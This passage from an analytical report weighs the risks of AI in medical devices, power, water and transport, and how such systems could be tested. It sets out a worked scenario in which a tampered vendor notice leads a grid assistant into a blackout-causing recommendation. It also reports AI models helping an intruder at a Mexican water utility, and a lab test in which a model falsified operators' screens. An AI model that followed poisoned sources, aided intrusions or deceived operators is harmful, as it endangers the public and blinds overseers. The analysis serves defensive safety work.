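Both claims could be true if the FDA treated the dose calculator as the device and the conversation as a way to enter data, like a keypad. But the agency's own definition of generative AI makes that reading awkward. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA's August discussion paper defined generative AI as models that "generate derived synthetic content", including text and audio. A model that writes its own replies to patients fits this definition, but one that only picks numbers out of speech, while the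 app answers in fixed sentences, might not.

It is also possible that UpDoc added the model after the clearance, or that the spokesperson overlooked the product. The public records show that the FDA cleared a dose calculator with conversational data entry, but not whether it evaluated a language model.

The company's announcement also describes agents that adjust medications, help with laboratory orders and coordinate with care teams, but the December clearance covers only insulin instructions for type 2 diabetes. A hospital that relied on the announcement alone could assume that the FDA had reviewed all of these functions.

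Steptoe attributes the clearance to the model not making the decisions, and expects later products to let the model make more of them. In September, UpDoc (2026) announced that ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, had chosen UpDoc to lead development of an autonomous clinical system.

Whether a product counts as generative is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. In January 2026 the health software company Welldoc asked the FDA to clear what it called a generative AI model, which predicts glucose up to two hours ahead for people who do not take insulin. A wrong forecast for these users might do little harm, such as prompting a snack at the wrong time.

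By contrast, DreaMed Diabetes' *DreaMed Receives FDA Clearance for MODI* (2026) announces an app that sends insulin doses directly to patients, and does not mention a language model. MODI takes its readings from a glucose sensor, which avoids speech-recognition errors in them. However, no clinician has to configure the initial settings or approve each dose, which removes a limit that UpDoc has.

The discussion paper's scale of independence ends at fully autonomous action, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Neither app is fully autonomous, because the patient still gives the injection. A pump that calculated and delivered the dose would be closer.

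### Surgical navigation and the limits of incident reports

Surgical guidance ranks below insulin devices because a surgeon can overrule it at once. But surgeons rely on guidance most where they cannot see. TruDi, a navigation system for sinus operations, shows them where their instruments are inside the patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to TruDi in 2021.

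In February 2026, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* compared reports the FDA received before and after the change. In about three years before it, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, an increase from fewer than three a year to roughly 25. The reports describe at least 10 injuries between late 2021 and November 2025, including a punctured skull base, a leak of fluid from around the brain, and two strokes after damage to a major artery.

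Both stroke patients sued. One lawsuit alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80 percent accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits, and Reuters could not verify them. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that there was "no credible evidence" linking the system or its AI to any injury.

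The company is right that the reports cannot prove cause. The FDA warns that such reports often lack detail and that several may describe one incident. They also don't show how many operations took place. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the number of reports could have risen ninefold with no change in risk. Publicity and lawsuits can also prompt people to report problems they would once have ignored. The two stroke cases are not independent, because the same surgeon performed both operations.

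Most of the reported injuries allegedly involved errors in locating the instruments, whereas the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. An ordinary tracking fault could give a wrong position without involving the AI. But if the software mislabelled the anatomy, a correctly tracked instrument could appear to be safely away from an artery it was about to touch.

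These objections weaken the case against the AI but don't rule out that it contributed to the injuries. An investigator would need the number of operations with and without the feature, to compare injuries per thousand operations, and logs showing what the screen displayed at the moment of injury. Without this data, the rise in reports is a good reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to conclude that the AI was responsible.

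Surgeons are now using AI guidance in riskier operations. In May 2026, a London hospital used it while removing a brain tumour, which TechSpot's *For the first time, AI guides surgeons through a brain tumor operation* (2026) describes as a first.

### Implants, monitors and scans

Medtronic's LINQ heart monitors are implants, but they belong with patient monitoring in the ranking because they record the heart's rhythm and do not provide treatment. Their AI filters out false alerts, which helps because staff who receive too many may start to ignore all alerts. But the filter can also remove a true alert, and then nobody knows there was anything to check. Medtronic acknowledges that its AI can misclassify real abnormal rhythms.

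Reuters found at least 16 reports that these monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that the device had missed one event and that no patient had been harmed. It attributed some of the other reports to data display problems and some to "user confusion". A display fault that keeps a clinician from seeing an alert can harm a patient just as an algorithm failure can.

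If an implant delivered treatment automatically, nobody could review the decision first. Replacing a faulty implant could require another operation, although a software update might correct some errors.

Imaging triage ranks last because it usually changes only the order in which radiologists read scans. If the tool misses a bleed, the scan waits its normal turn and a radiologist can still find it. An attacker could cause the same miss by hiding instructions in an image. Triage would rank higher in a hospital that left low-priority scans unread for days, or for strokes, where a short delay can cause permanent damage. Radiology also accounts for most AI devices, so a common error there could affect more patients than an error in any other use.

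Some imaging tools label anatomy as well as sorting images. Reuters cites a report to the FDA that Sonio Detect, which analyses prenatal ultrasound, mislabelled fetal structures. The report mentions no injury, and the tool's owner, Samsung Medison, said the report did not indicate a safety issue. Sonographers can easily correct obvious mislabelling, but a subtle error might lead to a wrong measurement.

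### What recalls add

Recalls are firmer evidence than incident reports because a maker or regulator has accepted that something needs correction. A recall does not always remove a device from use, and the remedy may be a software fix. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found that 60 of them, or 6.3 percent, accounted for 182 recall events. Each combination of a device and a recall number counted as one event, so there were fewer than 182 separate faults. The table shows the main causes the makers gave.

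| Cause | Recall events | Units affected |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement error | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazard | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 | 76,257 |

Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43 percent) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share that earlier research found for all 510(k) devices. That is a share of recalls; makers recalled about 3 percent of all AI devices in their first year. The comparison with earlier research may exaggerate the difference, because many AI devices were new when the study ended and had not had time for a late recall.

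Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for factors such as specialty and year of clearance. UpDoc had no clinical study of its FDA-cleared version, so it falls in the higher-risk group on this measure.

A later study supports the pattern less firmly. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024, and 43 were recalled. Recalls affected 7.8 percent of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6 percent of those with one. Adjusting for other differences narrowed the gap so much that the data were also compatible with no effect. Having a study on record may not mean much in any case, because only four of the 13 recalled devices with one had details of its design reported, according to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved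 AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*.

Ren and colleagues found that the most common problems among the 43 recalled products involved how people used the device. These affected 12 products, while software problems affected 11 and wrong or unexpected output affected 10. A product could have more than one kind of problem. Testing the algorithm alone would miss many of the problems with use.

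Two of the six implanted devices in the study had a recall. With so few devices, the true share could be from about 4 to 78 percent, so this result cannot support the high ranking of implants. That ranking is based on the consequences of failure.

Standalone software was recalled less often than software combined with hardware, at 2.1 percent against 12.1 percent. Apps such as UpDoc have no motor or battery to fail, but the lower recall rate does not necessarily show that they are safer, because a recall can happen only after someone notices a fault. A reading of 180 in place of 118 is harder to notice than a cracked casing because it looks like any other entry in the patient's record.

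## Where would failures matter most in power, water and transport?

A wrong command at a substation can harm people across a whole city because they share the same power lines, whereas a wrong insulin dose harms the patient who takes it. The table applies the five tests to four kinds of infrastructure and assumes that the AI's output takes effect. As with the medical uses, the entries are judgements.

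| Use | Worst likely harm | Can a person step in? | Reversible? | Would anyone notice? | Exposed at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid operation | A long blackout, which can kill people who depend on powered equipment or heating | For some minutes, until overloaded lines disconnect by themselves | Supply usually returns within hours or days | Yes, but perhaps not the cause | Up to millions of people |
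| Water treatment | Unsafe water at the tap | Often for hours, because tanks hold treated water | Not for anyone who has drunk it | Only if an instrument or a laboratory test shows it | Everyone the works supplies |
| Industrial process control | An explosion or a toxic release | For seconds or hours, depending on the process | No | Usually, unless a sensor is wrong | Staff and neighbours of one site |
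| Road vehicles | A fatal crash | Hardly ever, if nobody is driving | No | Yes | A few people per crash, but every car with the same software |

Failures would matter most in grid operation because the other three all need electricity, even if only for traffic lights. Water works operators have more time to respond than grid operators, but the extra time doesn't help if the only instrument that measures the disinfectant is wrong. A failure at a chemical plant can kill people faster than either, but it endangers a single site, and plants that handle dangerous materials usually have a separate protection system that does the same job as the float switch on our pump.

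Road vehicles are the hardest to rank because a single crash harms few people, but AI already has more authority on the road than in the other three, since a robotaxi steers and brakes by itself.

### Advice, settings and direct control

An AI system's authority determines how much harm it can do before anyone else is involved. At a waterworks that adds chlorine to kill germs, an AI that can only advise suggests lowering the target from 1.0 to 0.8 milligrams per litre, and an operator decides whether to do so. An AI that can change settings enters 0.8 itself, and an ordinary controller adjusts the dosing pump to match. If the setting is wrong, the controller's own limits and alarms still apply. An AI with direct control runs the pump from second to second, so those protections exist only if engineers have built them separately.

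Emerson's agents for power-plant control rooms only advise, and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory kept its trials of grid tools away from the live network. A maintenance agent described by the IEEE Computer Society recommends servicing a machine after a number of operating cycles instead of at fixed dates, and an operator reviews the evidence and decides. The next stage would be to test such recommendations in a simulated plant and give the agents more autonomy as the recommendations prove sound.

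Survey data suggest that plants have already gone further than this. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports that 37 percent of organisations surveyed by the SANS Institute, a security training company, had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Of the deployments in operation, 26 percent could write data or commands back to the control system, mostly through a cloud connection. Respondents didn't know whether another 26 percent could do so, so the true share is between 26 and 52 percent.

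It is easy not to know what the AI can do, because one company supplies it, another hosts it, a third made the controllers, and none of them documents what the combination can do. The survey does not separate changes to settings from direct commands. The SANS Institute (2026) presented the results with OPSWAT, a security vendor, so the survey's figures on threats call for more caution than this figure does.

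Michael Hoffman, who wrote the survey report, recommends several checks between the AI and the controller. Suppose a vessel normally runs at 60°C, its maker rates it for 95°C, and the AI outputs a setpoint of 90°C. A check against the equipment's limit would allow this setpoint. A cap of one degree a minute would spread the increase over half an hour, and a flag on values outside the normal range would alert the operator at the start. Hoffman also recommends that a person approve any change that affects safety.

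### A switching recommendation, step by step

An assistant that can only advise may still contribute to a blackout. In the grid scenario from Thapa and colleagues, a company that runs high-voltage lines uses a vendor's assistant to sort out incidents and support decisions. The assistant searches manuals, past tickets, notes on the network's layout, vendor notices and internal procedures. The scenario has no figures, so the ones below are invented.

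Grid operators normally keep enough spare capacity to survive the loss of any one line. For example, if four equal lines bring 1,200 megawatts (MW) into a city, each carries 300 MW. Losing one line raises the load on the other three to 400 MW each, which is still below the 450 MW that each can safely carry.

**The source.** An attacker alters a vendor notice that the assistant consults. The notice now gives the limit for each line as 650 MW.

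Weeks later, a storm knocks out one line, and an alarm suggests a switch on a second line is overheating. The operator asks the assistant what to do. It finds the notice, calculates that the two remaining lines would carry 600 MW each, and recommends disconnecting the second line for inspection. Given the true limit, the operator should start generators inside the city or reduce demand before disconnecting the line.

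The operator has a screen full of alarms, and the network has no reserve left, so another failure could overload it anyway. The recommendation cites a real procedure and its arithmetic is correct, so the operator accepts it.

Two lines now carry a third more power than they can withstand. Protection equipment disconnects one to prevent damage, which leaves the other with 1,200 MW, so it disconnects too. The city's demand then falls on a weaker link to the neighbouring network, and that link may fail too. The neighbour's planning software has processed the same vendor notice, so its operators try to restore supply over lines they believe can carry 650 MW.

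| Step | Safeguard that could stop it | How the safeguard could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted source | Verify who issued each notice and whether anyone has changed it | The attacker altered the notice at the vendor, before the vendor signed it |
| Unsafe recommendation | Recalculate the load on each line in separate software, using limits from the company's own records | Someone has copied the false limit into those records |
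| Acceptance | Require a second person's approval for any switching that would overload a line if another failed | The second person trusts the same notice, or has no time to check it |
| Spread | Withdraw the notice from every tool that uses it, and fall back on procedures that don't need the assistant | Nobody has a list of those tools |

The recalculation is the best of these safeguards. It rejects the recommendation because 600 is more than 450, and it would also do so if the assistant had hallucinated the limit or a clerk at the vendor had mistyped it. Control rooms already have software that calculates line loads, so the main task is to make sure nobody can skip the calculation. Verifying the notice would address only one of these causes. The second approval is the weakest safeguard because it depends on people who are in the same hurry. Restricting the assistant's permissions would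 not help here because it had none.

The table leaves out protection equipment because that equipment protects the lines rather than the supply. Thapa and colleagues add that protection systems that use AI could make a disturbance worse if two of them react to each other's corrections.

Each part of the scenario is realistic, but Thapa and colleagues do not present it as something that has happened. They call the evidence on spread between systems sparse. Of the 226 sources in their review, they classed only 23 as dealing with it, compared with 157 on new attack and defence capabilities. They also say that physical failures spread over hours, while AI-driven ones could spread at machine speed. This overstates the difference for electricity, where overloaded lines can disconnect within minutes without any AI.

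### One cause, many failures

The lines in this example fail in a cascade, with each failure overloading the next line. The false notice instead causes a common-mode failure, because it misleads both companies directly. Common-mode failures undermine the usual reason for having a backup.

Suppose a plant has two protection systems and each fails to respond once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. Now suppose that 5 percent of each system's failures come from a cause they share, such as the same software fault. The chance of a joint failure is then about

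0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000,

which makes it 50 times as likely. Two assistants built on the same foundation model might share far more than 5 percent of their failures, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that either was right.

The best documented case on the road began with a substation fire and involved no attack. The fire, on 20 December 2025, cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets, and a resident quoted by Fortune (2025) saw five of them crowding the intersection outside his home.

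Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains why. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the software could evidently handle them. But the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests, which created a backlog, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for an answer. Waymo then paused the service and had its cars pull over before returning them to their depots in groups.

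A queue like this can grow suddenly. Suppose 20 people can each answer one request a minute, or 1,200 an hour between them. At 1,100 requests an hour, nobody waits long. At 1,500, about a third more, the backlog grows by 300 an hour. After two hours, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that would have paused for a moment now blocks a junction for half an hour while its request reaches the front. These figures are invented, since Waymo has not said how many requests it received or how many people answered them.

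Each car behaved cautiously, and stopping to ask is a reasonable safe state for one car in normal traffic, but hundreds of cars doing it at once could block an ambulance. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of the same thing in an earthquake or a flood, and reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks. A car that cannot reach anyone will wait no matter how many staff are on duty. However, Waymo attributes the stalling to the backlog and does not mention the networks, so it is unclear how far the network failures contributed, if at all.

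Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation rule out of caution in its early days and was now adapting it to a larger fleet. It has also begun sending its cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but there will also be fewer checks when junctions are at their most chaotic.

Utilities that plan to have people approve AI agents' actions could find that requests arrive faster than operators can review them. One operator can easily review the requests of 20 maintenance agents on a calm day, but a storm that damages equipment across the region will prompt all 20 to send requests at once.

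### How AI shortens the defender's time

Intruders have done physical damage this year without any publicly known help from AI. By early August, they had hit water systems in at least seven US states through internet-accessible controllers, according to Help Net Security's *Your security program knows about the firewall, but does it know about the elevator?* (2026). Some of these attacks caused flooding and loss of pressure. A separate attack disabled a British gas-turbine plant for four days.

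AI mainly makes such attacks quicker to prepare. The clearest real case is an intrusion at a water and drainage utility serving Monterrey, Mexico, which the industrial security company Dragos disclosed in May 2026. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, an unknown intruder used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models in a campaign against several Mexican government bodies. Within hours of the intruder entering the utility's office network in January, Claude identified one server as a gateway to the plant's equipment, although the intruder had shown no knowledge of such equipment. Claude then tried to log in and failed. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the control systems.

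Dragos concluded that the AI had produced nothing new but had cut the time needed to develop attack software from days or weeks to hours. It also said it had not seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so its advice that prevention alone is no longer enough suits its business. Its statement that it had not seen autonomous AI used this way is more persuasive, because reporting a greater threat would help it sell more monitoring.

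By August the AI-assisted activity had reached the controllers themselves. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026), a joint US advisory, warns of AI-generated attack programs that look like ordinary monitoring tools and can read and change a controller's memory. The most targeted sectors include energy, water, chemicals and food. The agencies think the intruders are probably studying their targets and preparing for later disruption, so the advisory is evidence of intent and growing ability more than of damage.

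The targeted models include safety controllers, the programmable devices that some plants rely on to shut a process down. If a plant's normal controls and safety controls are reachable over the same network, it could lose both at once, which would be another common-mode failure.

In an October laboratory test, the US consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton let AI models attack an isolated copy of a factory network with real controllers, a motor and a robotic arm. The models achieved all eight of the test's objectives, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set in its lab* (2026). In one run, a model went from breaking through the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another test, a single supervisory gateway had open connections to 14 devices, including every programmable logic controller (PLC) the model had found.

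InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) describes the test's findings as preliminary and says that a person had to approve each dangerous step. Booz Allen didn't name the two models. Default passwords also made the laboratory attack easier, whereas in Monterrey a login page stopped the attack. Some defences helped in the laboratory. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and on one run a switch set to local control kept a motor from starting remotely.

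Even so, 16 minutes is very short compared with how long defenders take. In a second SANS survey, of 696 people who work with industrial systems, organisations detected only 41 percent of incidents within 24 hours. Thapa and colleagues argue that the time that matters runs beyond detection, until someone has contained the problem and confirmed it. If an alert takes 2 minutes to appear, an operator needs 10 to check it, a supervisor takes 15 to approve a response and disconnecting the network takes 5, the total is 32 minutes. An attack as fast as Booz Allen's would have been inside the control zone for 16 of those minutes.

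The owner of an AI-equipped plant would therefore need to show that its physical limits hold for at least the first half hour with nobody responding. The owner also has to defend any cloud connection through which the AI writes to the controls, and can't rely on an AI assistant to spot the intrusion. In the Booz Allen test, a model found that it could command the controllers and falsify the operators' screens at the same time. An assistant that read the same falsified data would report that the plant was running normally.

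### How long could people run it by hand?

When operators cannot trust their screens, they may have to disconnect the automation and run the plant by hand. In a survey reported in Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren’t so sure* (2026), only 15 percent of respondents said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours without central control. Another 34 percent said their processes partly could, and 40 percent didn't know.

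Security chiefs were more confident. All who answered expected the plant to keep running if intruders took over all the office IT, 62 percent of them by temporary manual control and the rest on plant systems cut off from the outside. A plant can withstand that more easily than losing central control, so the two groups do not directly contradict each other. There were also fewer security chiefs, and only 14 percent of them reported routine technical testing, so few had checked whether their plant would keep running.

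Water utilities appear better prepared. *Critical Cybersecurity for Safer Water Management* (Parsons, 2025) found that 61 percent had tested manual operation and confirmed that it worked, while 39 percent could not do it or were unsure. The 2024 survey set no minimum duration, so a plant that ran manually for only one afternoon might count as a success. *Cyber attacks are ‘unavoidable’… how do utilities cope?* (Faversham House, 2026) reports that Tim Charlesworth, an executive at the British company South East Water, questioned whether ten people sent to a treatment plant could turn the pumps on.

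Two days would cover many incidents. In a Honeywell survey of 603 managers in critical infrastructure, the most significant incidents caused 16.2 hours of downtime on average. But the British gas-turbine plant was down for four days, and the longest shutdown in the SANS survey lasted a year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*.

Staffing explains why the duration of a failure matters. Suppose a water company has six pumping stations and each needs one person when the automation is off. Twelve people on alternating 12-hour shifts can cover two days. Keeping that up on 40-hour weeks would take about 25 people, because six posts around the clock require 1,008 hours of work a week. A company that has used automation to run the stations with three people has too few for either, and those three may be out of practice.

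Often only a few employees have the knowledge needed to run a plant. In the SANS survey, 68 percent of organisations said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or put operations at severe risk, and 58 percent said they would have to stop operating within a year if their main automation vendor disappeared. An AI service that runs in the cloud could disappear overnight, and the plant would immediately need its manual procedures.

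Drills could show whether those procedures work, but they often leave out the people who would have to follow them. Security chiefs said their exercises required office IT security staff to take part in 83 percent of cases, and plant managers and front-line operators in 58 percent.

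## How much testing would show that such a system is safe enough?

A drill shows whether staff can cope after the automation fails. Before relying on it, the owner also needs evidence that it rarely fails dangerously. Engineers have an established way to get this evidence for ordinary software, but it depends on someone having written down in advance what the software should do.

### How engineers justify ordinary safety software

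The general standard for functional safety is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Engineers start with a hazard analysis, listing what could hurt someone and estimating how often it would happen. For example, if a pump's controller would overfill a tank of corrosive liquid about once a year, and the owner will tolerate one spill in 500 years, something else must stop the pump in at least 499 of every 500 cases.

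That job is a safety function. If the engineers build it in software, they write requirements precise enough to test, such as "cut the motor's power within one second of the level reaching 90 percent". They trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and they trace the code back to the requirements. This reveals any untested requirement and any code that no requirement calls for.

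The rigour of this work depends on the safety integrity level (SIL), a four-step scale of how dependable a safety function must be. The pump's limit of one failure in 500 demands falls in SIL 2. For functions that work continuously, such as braking control, the scale is based on dangerous failures per hour.

Engineers can use records of similar relays to calculate how often a relay will fail. Software does not wear out like a relay. Its faults are present from the start, and it fails when an input triggers one. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes development methods for software, with stricter methods at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). A SIL 3 rating for a program mainly reflects how it was developed, and can be given without measuring its failure rate.

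### Where a learned model breaks the chain

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, considers whether each method in IEC 61508 still works for AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it word for word. The table combines the technical report's main findings with their implications for LLMs and agents.

| Step | Ordinary code | Learned model |
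|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Engineers can list every command the controller can give | Still possible for a model with a few fixed outputs, but an LLM or agent has no complete list |
| Requirements | Engineers write them before the code | Training data replace much of the specification |
| Tracing | Each requirement leads to particular code | No particular weights correspond to a requirement |
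| Fixing one hazard | Engineers can usually add and test a safeguard separately | New training data for one hazard can change the response to another |
| Testing | Tests can exercise every line and branch | Running every line reveals little about inputs nobody tried |

The software around the model, such as the libraries that do its arithmetic, can still go through the usual process, but the weights are hard to assess that way.

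TR 5469 suggests linking each hazard to test data as a partial substitute for tracing. If a camera must stop the pump when a person comes too close, for example, the engineers would check that the test data has enough photographs of people near the pump, including enough at night, in rain and in protective clothing, and that small changes to a photograph don't change the camera system's output. This works because every photograph has a right answer. A question such as "why did the pump trip last night?" has many acceptable answers, so someone has to judge each response, and the judge's mistakes affect the result.

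### The rule of three

Even if engineers cannot trace a model's behaviour, they can count its failures. Suppose it fails on a share p of demands, each independent of the others. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. With 95 percent confidence, the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves open is the one that satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

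p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the insulin trial in which none of 16 patients had severe low blood sugar, the rule gives an upper limit of 3/16, or 19 percent. The exact formula gives 17 percent, and the two results get closer as the number of patients grows.

To show that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, testers need about 3,000 failure-free trials. To show no more than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, they need 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 3,400 device-years. Both limits are at the less demanding end of SIL 3.

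| Level | Most failures per demand | Clean trials needed | Most dangerous failures per hour | Clean device-years needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 34,000 |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a test that allows for one needs more than half as many trials again.

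Two papers made this argument about conventional software long before LLMs existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered an aircraft system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy that just met this limit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one. Finding and fixing faults during testing does not help enough. Extrapolating from the failure record of one experimental program, they estimated that the last fault that had to be fixed to meet the limit would take 340,000 years to appear.

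Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a different argument. If an observer knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, there is only an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failure. Anyone who claims a million failure-free hours after such a test must be relying mostly on what they believed before it, and needs good reasons for that belief.

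Systems that act rarely are easier to test. Butler and Finelli show that test time falls if a system receives few inputs and testers can run each one quickly. This is true of an app that adjusts an insulin dose every few days, because a computer can run its dosing rule on thousands of simulated patients in minutes. Recording 3,000 spoken glucose readings from varied speakers is also practical. Testers cannot shorten the testing of a brake controller in this way, because it makes many decisions a second.

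### What spoils the sum

The rule assumes independent trials, but test cases are often related. Suppose a carmaker tests a model on 3,000 video frames, 30 from each of 100 clips. If the frames in a clip pass or fail together, the carmaker has run only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Testing an LLM on 3,000 rewordings of a few dozen questions has the same weakness.

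A failure-free result also applies only to conditions like those in the test. If 300 of 3,000 trials took place at night, the night-time failure rate could still be 1 in 100. Littlewood and Strigini noted that nobody knew how to measure the stress an environment puts on software, so nobody could use a result from one site to predict how the software would perform at another. A hospital has this problem when it buys a model tested on another hospital's scanners.

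Updates weaken the earlier evidence, even when they repair a fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the damage from a bad repair has no upper limit. Only a long run without trouble can show that a repair was good. If a supplier replaced its model every month, a manufacturer would need about 41,000 devices running without a dangerous failure to collect 30 million hours before the next version arrived.

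The calculation assumes that inputs arrive as they do in ordinary use, which no longer holds when an attacker chooses them. A model that fails on one input in 10 million would almost certainly pass 3,000 random tests, but an attacker who finds such an input can send it every time.

Designers can reduce the testing by running several models and taking a vote only if the models seldom fail together. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone, so a blurred gauge that misleads one model will probably mislead another.

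### Benchmarks, trials and red teams

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with agreed answers. Even if the tasks match the real work, a perfect score on 500 of them is still consistent with an error rate of 0.6 percent. The same arithmetic applies to any test of a model, including the competency assessment that the FDA has proposed for generative devices.

An average score can also hide the errors that matter. If a model reads 98 percent of gauges correctly, the other 2 percent might all be gauges on full tanks that it reads as half full. Al-Refai and colleagues found a mismatch between benchmarks and operating requirements in power systems, vehicles and robots, computing centres, and communication networks.

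For agents, *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) proposes measuring whole runs, including how often the agent takes an unsafe action, whether it waits for confirmation, and whether people can interrupt it. These measures are closer to what a safety engineer needs. Testers can apply the rule of three to the share of runs with an unsafe action if they count each run as one trial. Counting each step of a 20-step run as a trial would make the evidence look 20 times stronger than it is.

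Clinical trials measure what happens to patients, including the effects of misreadings, ignored advice and hard-to-use screens, which no benchmark contains. They are the best evidence of benefit but are usually too small to rule out rare harm. A trial needs about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting even a doubling of severe events from 1 to 2 percent.

In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system fail, so it covers attacks by an adversary, which random testing does not. A single success proves that a weakness exists, but finding none is harder to interpret because the result depends on the testers' skill, tools and time, as the Gemini 4 Argon results showed. A manufacturer should therefore use red-teaming to find faults, and should not infer a failure rate when it finds none.

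### Proving instead of testing

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a system has a property for every permitted input. Suppose a tiny neural network recommends a stop level, in percent, of

60 + 10 × max(0, a) + 5 × max(0, b),

where a and b are sensor readings scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The highest possible result is 75, so the network can never recommend more than 80. No test could establish this so firmly, and the proof covers an attacker's inputs as well.

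Larger networks are much harder to verify. Each "max" unit is either on or off, so 300 of them have 2^300 combinations, a number with 91 digits. Verification programs avoid checking most combinations individually by bounding many at once, but the bounds grow looser with each layer until they are too loose to prove anything useful. In 2017 Katz and colleagues verified properties of networks with 300 units each, built for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Later tools have handled image classifiers with millions of weights, usually to show that small changes to one image don't change its label. The difficulty also depends on the network's design and on how wide a range of inputs the proof must cover, so there is no single size limit. LLMs have billions of weights, and TR 5469 calls formal proof "hardly possible" for a whole AI application.

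Better tools may raise these limits, but a proof covers a mathematical description of a system, and that description can be wrong. If the pump's level sensor sticks at half full, the tank overflows even though the proof is still valid. Littlewood and Strigini considered this mismatch between description and reality a more basic problem than mistakes in the proofs. An LLM's behavior lacks such a description, because nobody has formally defined good advice about a tripped pump. Proof is more practical for the small programs around a model, such as the one that checks whether a requested stop level is within its permitted range.

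### Safety cases and the new standards

A safety case combines separate pieces of evidence into one argument. For the pump run by an agent, the main claim might be that spills will occur less than once in 500 years. To support this, the engineers could claim that the agent cannot set a stop level above 80 percent, citing a proof of the range check. They could also claim that a separate switch works 499 times in 500, citing 1,500 trials without a failure, and that the switch does not share the controller's sensor, citing an inspection of the wiring. A reviewer can challenge each claim, for example by asking who can change the range check's limit.

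Littlewood and Strigini criticised how informally engineers combined test results, experience and good practice. Using probabilities, Littlewood and Strigini calculated that several favourable sources together raised confidence only modestly. For example, if a development method has produced five successes out of five and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the sixth product succeeds is (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or about 86 percent. A safety case for an LLM that rests on a benchmark score and the supplier's reputation would be weak for the same reason, however well its argument is laid out.

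Carmakers have the most developed guidance. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, was published in December 2024 and covers AI in production road vehicles. Its life cycle starts with the safety argument, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a model that estimates a battery's charge and the AI system around it, and leaves the rest of the vehicle function under ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for cars. According to its abstract, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the principles of machine learning without going into specific methods such as deep neural networks. ISO has listed it for revision since February 2026.

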